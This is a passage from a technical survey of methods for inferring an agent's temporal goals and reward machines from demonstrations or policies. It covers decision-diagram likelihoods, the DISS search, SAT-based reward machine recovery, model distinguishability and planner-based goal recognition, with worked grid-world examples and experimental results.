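The first step is to turn an episode into bits. Choosing among four actions takes two bits. The wind is encoded as fair coin flips, so a gust with probability 1/32 corresponds to five coins all coming up heads. A 10-step episode on the coloured tiles takes 70 bits, and the goal becomes a function that maps each 70-bit string to "yes" or "no". The bits follow the order of events, with each action before the coin flips that decide its outcome.

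Two rules shrink the tree of all such strings. The first removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place, and the second merges identical parts of the diagram into one copy. The program never builds the full tree, because it can combine small diagrams for the goal and for the robot's movements. Combining diagrams with *n* and *m* nodes using "and" gives a diagram with at most *n* × *m* nodes.

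The program then solves the soft Bellman equations on the diagram, working from the end to the start. An action can be spread over several bits, because taking "ln Σ exp" over pairs and then over the results gives the same value as taking it over all the actions at once. When the diagram skips an action bit because it makes no difference, both branches have the same value α, and ln(exp(α) + exp(α)) = α + ln 2, so the program adds ln 2 for each skipped action bit. Skipped coins need no correction, because the average of α and α is α.

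A demonstration records where the robot went but not the results of the coin flips, so a SAT solver looks for flips that account for each observed move. The program can then follow the demonstration through the diagram and multiply the probabilities of the robot's choices.

### A small diagram worked by hand

A robot stands one square from yellow and has two steps to get there. At each step it can wait (0) or try to move forward (1), and a fair coin decides whether the attempt works (1) or the robot slips back (0). An episode has four bits: move 1, coin 1, move 2 and coin 2. The full tree of episodes has 15 branching points and 16 leaves.

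If the robot waits, the first coin doesn't matter. Waiting and slipping both leave it one square away with one step left, so they can share the rest of the diagram. If the first attempt works, nothing later matters. Four branching nodes remain:

| Node | If 0 | If 1 | Value with λ = ln 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin 2 | failure | success | ½(0 + ln 9) = ln 3 |
| move 2 | failure | coin 2 | ln(1 + 3) = ln 4 |
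| coin 1 | move 2 | success | ½(ln 4 + ln 18) ≈ ln 8.49 |
| move 1 | move 2 | coin 1 | ln(4 + 8.49) = ln 12.49 |

The 18 in the third row includes the correction. Success after one step skips the second move, so its value is ln 9 + ln 2 = ln 18.

The modelled robot tries on the first step with probability 8.49/12.49, or 68%. If it still has to, it tries on the second step with probability 3/4. Without the correction, the first probability would be 60%.

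Suppose the robot tries twice and slips both times. The probability of its choices is 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.51 if it wants to reach yellow, against 0.25 if it acts at random, so the failed attempt is about twice as likely if the robot has that goal. Under the older formula, the same attempt would be evidence against the goal. The modelled robot succeeds 59% of the time and a random one 44%, so failure would be 0.41/0.56 = 0.73 times as likely for the modelled robot as for the random one.

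With *k* steps instead of two, this diagram has 2*k* branching nodes, while the tree has 4^*k* leaves. For 10 steps, that is 20 nodes against about a million leaves. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the bits. If all ten moves came before any of the coins, the diagram would need a separate node for every combination of attempts, or 1,024 nodes at that point alone.

### How large the diagram can get

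Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the number of nodes is at most

τ (log₂|*A*| + *q*) × 2^*q* × |*A*| × |*S*| × |*S*_φ|,

where *q* is now the number of coins per step and |*S*_φ| the number of states in an automaton that checks the goal. The first factor counts the bits in an episode. The rest bounds the number of different situations at each bit, since only the robot's position, the automaton's state and the current action and coins can affect the outcome. The bound grows linearly with the number of steps and quasi-linearly with the number of actions, meaning in proportion to |*A*| log |*A*|.

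The theorem assumes a finite horizon, a finite set of states that the observer can see, and movements that a few coin flips can closely approximate. Each extra coin flip doubles the bound. The automaton has at least 4.3 billion states for the robot that must repeat an earlier five-digit code, and in the worst case it is as large as the original tree. The method is therefore polynomial only in the size of the automaton, which may itself be exponentially large.

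If the observer already has a small automaton, planning on the product of world and automaton also avoids the tree. Unlike this approach, the diagram merges equivalent histories even if nobody has worked out in advance what the robot needs to remember, and it compresses symmetries and skips steps that make no difference. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) notes in *Specifications from Demonstrations* that almost all functions of *n* bits have intractably large diagrams, because there are far more functions than small diagrams. The method therefore relies on ordinary goals being among the exceptions that have small diagrams.

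On the coloured tiles they are. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia gave their program six unlabelled demonstrations of the full task, with a limit of 10 steps. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The program scored eight goals:

| Goal | Nodes | Build time | Log likelihood relative to no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no goal ("true") | 1 | 0.48 s | 0 |
| avoid red | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
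| reach yellow | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| avoid red, reach yellow | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| avoid red, don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
| reach yellow, don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 2 s | 15 |
| all three | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

For a four-state automaton, the theorem's upper bound is 2.3 million nodes, and an explicit table over steps, positions, actions and automaton states would have 10,240 entries. The diagram for the full task has 577 nodes. The saving over the table is smaller for "avoid red", where the diagram has 1,797 nodes and the table would have 5,120 entries.

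The true goal scored highest despite the failed demonstration. It scored 12 higher than the next-best goal, which means the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under the true goal. The effect of adding a clause also depends on the other clauses. Adding "avoid red" to "reach yellow" alone lowers the score by 1, but adding it raises the score by 12 if the drying clause is already included.

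These eight goals were chosen by hand. At 1.6 seconds each, scoring all 69 billion four-state automata would take about 3,500 years.

### Using implications to skip candidates

The 2017 paper already included a way to skip some candidates. Suppose two goals fit exactly the same demonstrations, and every trace that achieves the first also achieves the second. A random agent achieves the first, stricter goal less often, so its *q* is lower and its likelihood is higher. The observer can therefore ignore the second goal.

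Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues ordered 930 candidate formulas by implication and searched from the strictest upwards. They computed *q* only for formulas that fit more demonstrations than every formula directly below them, which took 172 computations and about 95 seconds. With the clauses about red and yellow already known, the search found the exact drying clause from five demonstrations.

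This shortcut doesn't work for the causal model, where a stricter goal is not always more likely. Removing a route from the set of successes can make the robot's chosen moves look like the only good ones, but it can also make them look risky, because a slip may now lead to failure. The method also has to visit every candidate at least once, so it can't handle an infinite class.

### Turning surprise into labelled examples

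Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) doesn't go through a list. It starts from a guess, finds what the guess fails to explain and changes it there. The observer needs a planner that predicts what an agent with a given goal would do, and a learner that finds small automata for labelled traces. The search repeats these steps:

1. The learner proposes a small automaton that fits the current labelled examples. At first there are none.
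2. The planner works out how an agent with that goal would behave and how surprising this makes the demonstrations.
3. The program picks a point where the agent could have left the demonstrated path, favouring points with a large effect on the surprise.
4. It samples a likely path that leaves at that point and reverses its label. A path that the current automaton accepts becomes a negative example, and one that it rejects becomes a positive example.
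5. It adds this example to the others and returns to step 1.

Choosing the point in step 3 requires a measure of its effect. Let *V*ₖ be the value of leaving the demonstrations at point *k*. The surprise *h* changes with *V*ₖ at the rate

∂*h*/∂*V*ₖ = Σ (*p*ᵢₖ − *p*ⱼₖ),

where the sum runs over all the agent's moves in the demonstrations and each move leads from a point *i* to a point *j*. The probability *p*ᵢₖ is that of an agent at *i* following the demonstrations as far as *k* and leaving them there.

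Suppose a wet robot goes to brown, although under the goal "reach yellow, never touch red" it would have taken the shortcut straight to yellow with probability 0.8. This move contributes 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, where the second term is 0 because a robot that has gone to brown can no longer leave at the earlier point. Now suppose the move before it had probability 0.5 and, for simplicity, there is no wind. That move contributes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.4, since a less valuable shortcut would give the robot less reason to make that earlier move. The total is 0.4, which is positive, so making the shortcut less valuable would make the demonstration less surprising.

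The program can lower that value by marking the direct route as a failure. In the original puzzle, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues found the largest effect at this point, where the wet robot passes up the direct route. The learner then has to find an automaton that rejects this route, and a simple way is to require a visit to brown after blue. If the total had been negative, the program would have added a success instead, for example a path on which a robot that slips can still recover.

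Chou and colleagues also turned unused shortcuts into negative examples, but they assumed nearly optimal demonstrations in a world without chance. DISS makes neither assumption, so its guesses can be wrong and it needs a way to undo them. It searches by simulated annealing, which always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one, and it regularly returns to one of the best candidates found so far. The search aims to reduce the total description length, which is the same sum of automaton size and surprise as before.

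### Two searches on the coloured tiles

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues tested DISS on the 8-by-8 grid with a horizon of 15 steps. The incremental experiment used the original puzzle, in which the observer had one unfinished trace and needed to find only the drying clause. In the monolithic experiment, the observer knew none of the clauses and considered all automata over the four colours. It had two complete demonstrations. In one, the agent went directly to yellow, and in the other, it slipped into the water and dried off before reaching yellow.

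They compared DISS with two baselines. One enumerated automata from the smallest up, and the other was DISS with the departure points picked at random. The running times were:

| Experiment | DISS | Random departure points | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |
| monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |

Planning for each new automaton took most of the running time. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues therefore prefer to count iterations, and note that comparing times would favor DISS, since it often returned to automata it had already scored. DISS found better automata in far fewer iterations than either baseline. In the incremental experiment, it needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton. In the monolithic experiment, the description length dropped sharply at iteration 15, when the search found that touching red means permanent failure.

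Vazquez-Chanlatte repeated the experiments in his thesis with different settings and took the median of five runs. When the search concentrated on the most surprising points, it took 10 to 30 iterations in the monolithic experiment and one or two in the incremental one, where enumeration took 13. Planning took 4 to 10 seconds per automaton, so enumeration was only a minute or two slower on the easier, incremental problem. The search's advantage over enumeration should matter more when the right automaton comes much later in the enumeration, but neither experiment tests this.

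Both searches found that the robot must visit brown between blue and yellow. The inferred automata still differed from the true task, mainly in how they treated traces that continue past a tile where the robot's episode is effectively over, given this map and only 15 steps. Many of these alternatives had the same description length, so the demonstrations could not distinguish them. Similarly, demonstrations on a map with no red squares cannot show that the robot avoids red.

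The program removed plain squares from the examples and merged repeated colours, which steered the learner away from automata that count steps.

### Several small automata instead of one

The robot's task joins three clauses with "and", so a single automaton has to encode all three together. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* replaces that automaton with a set of automata, and a trace satisfies the task only if all of them accept it. A single automaton for two independent ordering tasks needs nine states, but a pair of much smaller automata can represent the same tasks.

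The method adapts a SAT encoding for learning one automaton. Every automaton in the set must accept each positive example, but a negative example needs only one automaton to reject it. "Smallest" becomes ambiguous for a set, because a pair with two and four states is neither larger nor smaller than a pair with three states each. The program searches the possible combinations of sizes and returns every solution that has no smaller alternative.

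This is slower than learning a single automaton. With 10 labelled examples and a 10-minute limit, the program could handle up to 11 automata over two symbols or 8 over four symbols. With two automata over four symbols, it could handle up to 190 examples.

DISS generated fewer than 60 examples on the coloured tiles, well within this range. With the new learner, it recovered the exact task as three automata, in about the same time as before and from the same two demonstrations. The improvement therefore came from the preference for goals that split into simple parts. As with Bolt, this preference helps most when the goal can be split that way.

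### Limits

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave continuous movement and goals without a deadline to future work. They can handle episodes of varying length by giving each step a fixed chance of being the last. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte argues that DISS itself could work in a continuous world, because it needs only the planner's predictions along the demonstrations. It would still need a planner for such a world, and the one based on decision diagrams requires a finite number of states.

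They also warn that an arbitrary prior can make the search much harder, although a good prior prevents overfitting and the observer may need many demonstrations without one. The 2017 shortcut skips a loose goal when a stricter one fits the same demonstrations. But if the loose goal could have a much higher prior, the observer would have to score both.

DISS can also mislabel paths when two actions have the same effect. In a corner of the grid, for example, moving left and moving down might both leave the robot where it is. If a successful demonstration ends with a move left, DISS may treat moving down as an alternative and mark that path as a failure, even though it is equivalent to the demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent until some candidate goal gives them different values.

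All the DISS experiments use one small map, at most two demonstrations and four predefined colours. *L*LM*, which a later section covers, adds a language model as another source of information about the task. *LATMOS* (2025) addresses the predefined vocabulary by learning the whole task automaton, including the alphabet of events it reads, from sequences of observations.

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) gives the observer an additional input, a safety formula. Every trace that violates the formula serves as a negative example, so there may be infinitely many negative examples. The observer aims to learn both the task automaton and the demonstrator's preferences among ways to complete the task. The demonstrations may come from a different environment from the one where the robot will work. However, every demonstration has to succeed, so the method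 cannot use failed attempts, as the causal likelihood can.

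## Reward machines recovered from an agent's policy

DISS works from one or two demonstrations, so its results depend on a guess about which of the agent's alternatives count as failures. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) remove the need for this guess by assuming far more data. Their observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities after every possible sequence of events up to some length. They prove that a finite length is enough to recover the goal, as far as behaviour in that environment can reveal it.

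The goal is a reward machine, which can represent tasks that an agent achieves to different degrees and tasks without a deadline. The decision-diagram method excludes both. The observer knows how the world works and which label, such as "blue", each world state has, but can't see the rewards or the machine's current state. Shehab and colleagues call the machine's states nodes to distinguish them from world states.

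### The prefix tree policy

The agent knows its node *u* and chooses actions based on *u* and the world state *s*. It follows the same rule as the causal model in the previous section, P(*a*) = exp(*Q* − *V*), except that the task never ends and rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. In the tests, γ is 0.9.

Since the observer cannot see *u*, Shehab and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour by the labels so far. The prefix tree policy gives the action probabilities for every world state *s* and every label sequence σ that can end there:

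P(*a* | *s*, σ) = P(*a* | *s*, *u*(σ)),

where *u*(σ) is the node that the machine reaches after σ. The observer knows the left-hand side and has to find a machine that explains it. A prefix tree policy of depth *l* covers all sequences of up to *l* labels.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given world if optimal agents for them have the same prefix tree policy. Renaming the nodes gives an equivalent machine, and so does adding 1 to every reward, because this raises the value of every option by the same amount. The observer cannot distinguish equivalent machines by watching behaviour in that world, so it looks for the smallest machine equivalent to the true one.

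### Different behaviour means a different node

The method depends on a lemma: if the agent's action probabilities in the same world state *s* differ after two label sequences, then the sequences lead to different nodes. If they led to the same node *u*, the action probabilities would be the same, because they depend only on *s* and *u*.

Suppose the robot on the coloured tiles is on a plain square and can reach yellow either directly or through brown. After "plain, blue, plain" it favours going through brown, but after "plain, blue, brown, plain" it favours the direct route. The machine must therefore have different nodes for a wet robot and a dry one. The observer can infer this without being told which route is a success.

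Two histories that lead to the same behaviour may still lead to different nodes of the reward machine, so the observer learns only from differences in behaviour.

### From pairs of histories to a machine

Each pair of sequences with different behaviour becomes a constraint for a SAT solver. For a machine with *n* nodes, the variable *b*(*i*, *k*, *j*) is true if label *k* moves the machine from node *i* to node *j*. Four nodes and four labels give 64 variables. The solver looks for values that satisfy these constraints:

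- From each node, each label leads to exactly one node.
- The two sequences in every distinguishing pair end in different nodes.
- If the observer knows that the machine is non-stuttering, a label that has just moved the machine into a node keeps it there when repeated.

Shehab and colleagues write the current node as a list of zeros with a single 1. The variables for each label form a matrix that turns one node's list into the next node's. For a pair of sequences, multiplying by the matrices along each sequence gives the list for the node it reaches, and the constraint forbids the two lists from having a 1 in the same place.

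The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. A single distinguishing pair rules out the one-node machine, which is an ordinary Markovian reward.

Once the solver has found the transitions, the observer can treat each combination *x* of world state and node as a single state and read the agent's action probabilities there from the prefix tree policy. The rule for the agent's choices then gives

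ln P(*a* | *x*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(*x*′)] − *V*(*x*),

where *x*′ is the next combination and E is the average over the effects of chance. Since the observer knows P, the only unknowns are the rewards *r* and the values *V*, and the equations are linear in both. Shehab and colleagues also require the reward to depend only on the node and the next label, as it does in a reward machine. This stage is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and it is much easier than finding the transitions.

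### How long the histories have to be

An agent might behave in a new way only after a very long history, so a machine that fits every sequence of 10 labels could fail at 11. Shehab and colleagues prove that this cannot happen beyond a certain depth. If the true machine has at most *u*_max nodes and the world has |*S*| states, a prefix tree policy of depth

|*S*| × *u*_max²

is enough to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

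The proof removes loops from long histories. Suppose the learned machine satisfies every constraint up to this depth, but some longer pair of histories contradicts it. Both histories end in the same world state and the learned machine puts them in the same node, but the agent behaves differently after them. If the true and learned machines run side by side as the world changes, each step has one of at most |*S*| × *u*_max² combinations of world state, true node and learned node.

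A history with more steps than that must repeat a combination. Cutting the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that is still possible and ends in the same combination. Repeating this brings both histories within the depth limit. Each still ends in the same world state and true node as before, so the agent still behaves differently after one than after the other, and the two still share a learned node. But the constraints already covered this shortened pair, so the learned machine would have violated one of them.

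### The patrol task

A robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order on a 4-by-4 grid, and sometimes slips into a neighbouring square. Its reward machine has four nodes to keep track of which room comes next. After the labels AB, the robot should go to C, but after ABCB, when it has reached C and slipped back into B, it should go to D. Its action probabilities on the same square in B therefore differ between the two sequences, so the sequences must end in different nodes.

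The bound for this task is 16 × 4² = 256. No computer could store a policy that deep, because even two labels per step would give about 10^77 sequences of 256 labels. In practice, depth 6 was enough. The solver found six machines with four nodes, and all six were the true machine with different names for the three nodes other than the start.

The observer can stop once all the remaining candidates are copies of one another, even before reaching the theorem's depth. More data can only remove candidates, never the true machine, so it would not change the answer.

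The non-stuttering assumption lets the observer shorten AAABC to ABC and discard pairs that differ only in repetitions. On the patrol task, this left 7,264 of the 168,341 distinguishing pairs and cut the solver's time from 6.97 to 0.81 seconds. The time needed to pass the constraints to the solver fell by even more. The assumption also holds for the robot's task on the coloured tiles, since a second step in the water leaves the robot just as wet, but it fails for a goal such as "stand on blue for exactly three steps".

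Shehab and colleagues tested three other tasks, all with the non-stuttering assumption:

| Task | World states | Theorem's bound | Depth used | Distinguishing pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| patrol with hallways between rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| stack blocks in arrangements *a*, *b*, *c* in turn | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |
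| stack *a* then *b*, avoiding *d* | 60 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s |

The grid with hallways has only nine squares, so its bound is lower, but it requires longer histories because the shortest route to the last node is A, hallway, B, hallway, C instead of A, B, C. The theorem's bound is therefore a poor guide to how much data a task requires.

### More than a thousand machines that fit

In the last task, a robot moves three blocks among three piles. If it makes arrangement *a* and then *b* without passing through *d*, it enters a success node and receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through *d*, it receives a reward of 0.2 once, enters a failure node and receives nothing more.

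The true machine has four nodes, but with *u*_max = 4 more than 1,000 machines fit the data. The robot gets a reward of 1 per step after success and 0 after failure, whatever it does, so in both cases it acts completely at random. No distinguishing pair can therefore separate the success node from the failure node, and the solver can arrange the transitions around them in many ways.

With *u*_max = 3, the solver finds one machine, up to renaming, and it is smaller than the true one. It merges success and failure into one state, but it can still give different rewards on the transitions into that state, so the merge doesn't imply that the observer thinks the robot is indifferent between them. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a single reward of 10 on success gives the robot the same incentives.

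For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, the stream of rewards would be worth 100, while the single reward would still be worth 10. The smaller machine predicts this robot's behavior in this world just as well, but it might work less well as a goal for another agent.

### Identifiable but not tractable

The theorem is about information and doesn't guarantee that the calculation will be fast. On these examples the SAT solver avoids trying every transition table, but its worst-case running time is exponential. The number of label sequences can also grow exponentially with depth, so even writing down the constraints can become infeasible. By the standard used here, the method is fast in practice on small machines but not tractable.

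It also assumes exact policies. An observer who estimates a probability near 0.5 from 100 visits will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, so two histories that lead to the same node will almost always appear to lead to slightly different behaviour. If the observer turned every such difference into a constraint, the solver would add unnecessary nodes or find no machine at all. Enough demonstrations will cover every history, because the modelled agent takes every action with nonzero probability, but a history that occurs once in 10,000 runs will take about a million runs to be seen 100 times.

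*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the version published later that year, extends the results to observers who have only demonstrations from an optimal policy. Its examples include a robot arm that moves continuously and data from experiments with mice.

### When the observer can see the rewards

In most earlier work on learning reward machines, the learner is given the rewards. For example, *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Icarte, 2019) treats the problem as discrete optimisation over an agent's own experience. If the same action in the same situation yields different rewards after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. A learner that has the rewards does not need an agent model or a complete policy.

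This problem can be solved in polynomial time with suitable data. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) first builds a tree with a separate node for every label sequence in the data. It then merges nodes unless the merge, together with any others it forces, would create conflicting rewards. A node that cannot merge with any accepted node is itself accepted.

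The result is the smallest correct machine if the data are structure complete, which requires the traces to visit every node and use every transition. Whenever two histories in the data lead to different nodes, the data must also contain direct evidence of the difference. The running time is then proportional to the product of the tree's size, the number of nodes in the true machine, the number of labels and the largest number of recorded outputs at any node. The completeness condition avoids the NP-hardness of learning from arbitrary samples.

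Wu and colleagues compared their method with one based on hidden Markov models and one based on integer programming:

| Grid | State merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3, 3 task phases | 1.3 s | 104 s | 5.3 s |
| 4-by-4, 4 task phases | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5-by-5, 5 task phases | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The method works only in deterministic environments. The agent may also see only part of the current state, which creates a second reason to remember the past. In one example, a door opens only if the agent has already picked up a key, but the agent's current observation does not include the key. Wu and colleagues first learn a separate automaton for such facts, then learn the reward machine. On a 25-by-25 grid with 1,000 traces, the reward machine had 2 states with the first step and 218 without it.

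The same confusion could affect an observer who sees only behaviour. Under Shehab and colleagues' lemma, every difference in behaviour comes from the reward machine. But a robot whose goal is simply "reach yellow" will behave differently on the same square before and after it finds the charging point. An observer who assumes that the robot knows the whole map would add a node to the goal to explain the change. Habits could have the same effect, and a later section covers agents whose way of planning is unknown.

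### When the labels are unknown too

The methods so far assume that someone has already chosen the events that matter, such as "room A" and "blue". Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop this assumption. The observer sees which squares the agent visits and knows its action probabilities after each sequence of squares. The solver has to assign a label to each square and find the machine's transitions at the same time.

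The lemma still holds, with sequences of squares in place of sequences of labels, and so does the bound |*S*| × *u*_max². On the patrol task, depth 9 was enough to recover both the rooms and the machine. The solver found 36 solutions, which differed only in naming, since there are six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels.

This requires far more data, because many sequences of squares correspond to the same sequence of rooms. At depth 9 there were about 414 million distinguishing pairs, which took up almost 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a random sample of them.

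Most of these pairs are redundant, so the active version of the method chooses which histories to ask about:

1. Solve the problem at a shallow depth and collect the candidates that fit.
2. Generate pairs of longer histories that end on the same square.
3. Prefer pairs that split the candidates evenly, so that about half of them put the two histories in the same node and half do not.
4. Ask for the agent's action probabilities after the histories in the best pairs.
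5. If the probabilities for a pair differ, discard every candidate that put the two histories in the same node. Then repeat with longer histories.

On the patrol task, 1,152 candidates remained at depth 6. Five queries that each halved the candidates would leave only the 36 correct ones, since 1,152 / 2⁵ = 36. Real queries are less efficient because a pair that leads to the same behaviour eliminates no candidates. With 250 queries per depth, evaluated on a sample of 200 candidates, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the correct set by depth 13, compared with 83.3% for a sample of 100. Queries chosen at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

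| | All histories, depth 9 | Chosen histories, depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Distinguishing pairs | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The method saves much less time than memory because it still has to solve the depth-6 problem exhaustively, which took about 2,350 seconds. On a second task, in which the robot carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, the method found the correct set in all 15 trials by depth 12. Random queries had made no useful progress by depth 20.

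To use these queries, the observer must be able to find out exactly how the agent would act after a chosen history. This is stronger access than watching the agent, but it differs from asking a teacher about the goal, which a later section covers. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not a complete practical method. The method requires finitely many states and actions, and they leave the handling of errors in the estimated probabilities to future work.

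### Data that can never settle the question

When an observer's probabilities stop changing, more data of the same kind may eventually help or may never help. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows how to tell these cases apart when there are two candidate models. Each model describes an environment whose responses to actions depend on history through a finite automaton. The paper does not cover goal inference, but the same difficulty arises there.

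If both models give the same probability to every history that the data-collecting policy can produce, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule. The odds between the models then stay at their prior value, no matter how many traces the observer sees.

Murjani and Patel show with a counterexample that a policy can visit every state without revealing which model is correct. An agent sees "left" or "right" at random on its first step and can then wait or run. Waiting produces another random signal. Running reveals the first signal again in one model and produces a random signal in the other. If the agent always waits, it visits both of the states that record a signal, each half the time, but learns nothing about which model is correct. If it waits, sees "left", runs and sees "right", it can rule out the first model.

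Murjani and Patel run two models side by side to find out whether a policy can separate them, much as in the cycle-removal proof for two reward machines. Their algorithm, PEC, searches for a reachable pair of states in which the policy sometimes takes an action on which the models differ. If there is no such pair, the models are indistinguishable under that policy. Otherwise PEC returns the pair and the action, which amounts to an experiment that would separate the models.

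The running time is proportional to the number of state pairs times the number of actions and observations, regardless of history length. This assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history. PEC gave the same answer as a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried, and it took 4.65 seconds to certify a case with about a million state pairs.

The experiment may need to be several steps long. In one benchmark, the agent must take two different actions in order, and neither is informative alone. A rule that picks the most informative next action found nothing, while a search over whole sequences found the right one. Random exploration also does badly when the informative step comes late. In a corridor that requires eight correct actions in a row, five designed trajectories gave about 50 times as much evidence as five random ones, measured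 by average log Bayes factor.

If two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment, they assign the same likelihood to any given trace there, so the odds between them never change, whichever histories the observer asks about. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see the agent in a different environment, such as a map where the safe route and the short route differ.

The observer could also use a check like PEC to decide when to stop. Shehab and colleagues currently wait until only renamings of one machine remain, but they note that they could stop once all the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent. Because equivalence is transitive, checking 1,152 candidates would take at most 1,151 comparisons. This only works if the observer can list the candidates. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether the data single out one member of a hypothesis class defined by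 a rule, such as all machines with up to ten nodes.

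## Goals inferred by simulating the agent's planning

Shehab and colleagues' method needs the agent's full policy, which few observers will have. An observer who has seen part of one attempt can instead use a planner to check how well the attempt fits each possible goal. Researchers first did this with short lists of final-state goals, such as "be at the charging point". They have since extended it to temporal goals, to plans that fail, and to sets of goals too large to list by hand.

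### Two plans for each goal

Planning researchers call this task goal recognition. The observer has a description of the world, a list of possible goals and some of the agent's actions. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to solve it with an ordinary planner. As Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, explain, the planner finds two plans for each goal *g*: the cheapest one that agrees with the observations and the cheapest one that does not. If these cost *c*₁ and *c*₂, then

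P(observations | *g*) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(*c*₁ − *c*₂))).

The probability is above one half if agreeing with the observations saves the agent effort, and below one half if it costs extra effort.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), in the bottom-left corner of a grid, and pays 1 for each move. It may be heading for A at (4, 0), B at (0, 4) or C at (4, 4), all equally likely beforehand. The observer sees it pass through (2, 0). With β = 1, the calculation is:

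| Goal | Cheapest plan through (2, 0) | Cheapest plan avoiding it | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 63% |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.02 | 1% |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 36% |

The square (2, 0) lies on a shortest route to A and on one to C, but A scores higher because a robot going to A would have to detour to miss the square. A robot going to C has many equally short routes that miss it.

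The observer needs six plans here, two for each goal, but not action probabilities for every state. Finding a plan is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a planner with a good estimate of the distance to the goal may examine only a tiny part of the transition system.

### Temporal goals compiled into the world

Ordinary planners accept only goals about the final state. To use them for LTLf goals, Pereira and colleagues build the task automaton into the description of the world:

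1. Convert the formula into a deterministic automaton with an existing tool.
2. Add one new fact for each automaton state, such as "the automaton is in *wet*".
3. Add an artificial action that updates these facts, and a switch that makes the planner alternate between real actions and updates.
4. Replace the formula with the goal "the automaton is in an accepting state".

For the coloured tiles, the planner would then try to reach the automaton state "done". Pereira and colleagues prove that the new problem has a solution exactly when the original one does. The temporal goal has become a final-state goal in a larger world, although the automaton's size can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

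They also allow goals in past-time logic, which looks backwards from the last step of the trace. In this logic, φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after that. With H for "at every step so far", the robot's task becomes

yellow ∧ H ¬red ∧ (H ¬blue ∨ (¬blue S brown)).

The last part means that the robot either has never been on blue or has not been on blue since it last visited brown. Past-time logic can express the same goals as LTLf, but the best known translations between the two take triply exponential time in the worst case, so it is better to write each goal directly in the logic that suits it.

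Actions in these worlds can have several outcomes. In one world, a car may get a flat tyre on any road and can change it only where there is a spare. A fixed sequence of actions isn't enough, so the planner returns a policy that covers every outcome. The observer lists the policy's possible runs, ignoring repeated loops, and calculates the average number of steps remaining after each action. On a two-road trip, one step remains after the first drive if the tyre holds and two if it doesn't, so the average is 1.5.

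A goal scores well if the observed actions occur in its runs with few steps left, relative to the other goals. Actions that never occur in its runs count heavily against it, as do pairs of actions in the wrong order. The method requires one policy per goal, whereas Ramírez and Geffner needed two plans per goal. But it favours nearby goals over distant ones, even when the observed action is equally sensible for both. The score averages over the observed actions, whereas a likelihood would multiply their probabilities, so further evidence of the same kind does not make the observer more certain. In Pereira and colleagues' own example, the method nearly rules out one of three goals and leaves the other two at 52% and 47.5%.

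They tested the method in six worlds, with about 390 problems for each type of goal and four or five candidates per problem. The candidates often included the same two subgoals in opposite orders. For each type of temporal goal, the table shows how often the method identified the true goal after seeing 10%, 30% or all of the actions:

| Type of goal | 10% | 30% | All | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
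| φ eventually | 74% | 86% | 95% | 232–273 |
| φ, and ψ at a later step | 68% | 84% | 94% | 127–136 |
| φ until ψ | 79% | 91% | 97% | 208–218 |
| φ at the end, ψ at some point | 73% | 84% | 97% | 141–156 |
| φ at the end, no ψ since χ | 76% | 87% | 94% | 169–174 |

At the 10% level, the observer had seen only two to four actions on average. The method also wrongly returned 2% to 18% of the other candidates, depending on the goal type and the share of actions seen.

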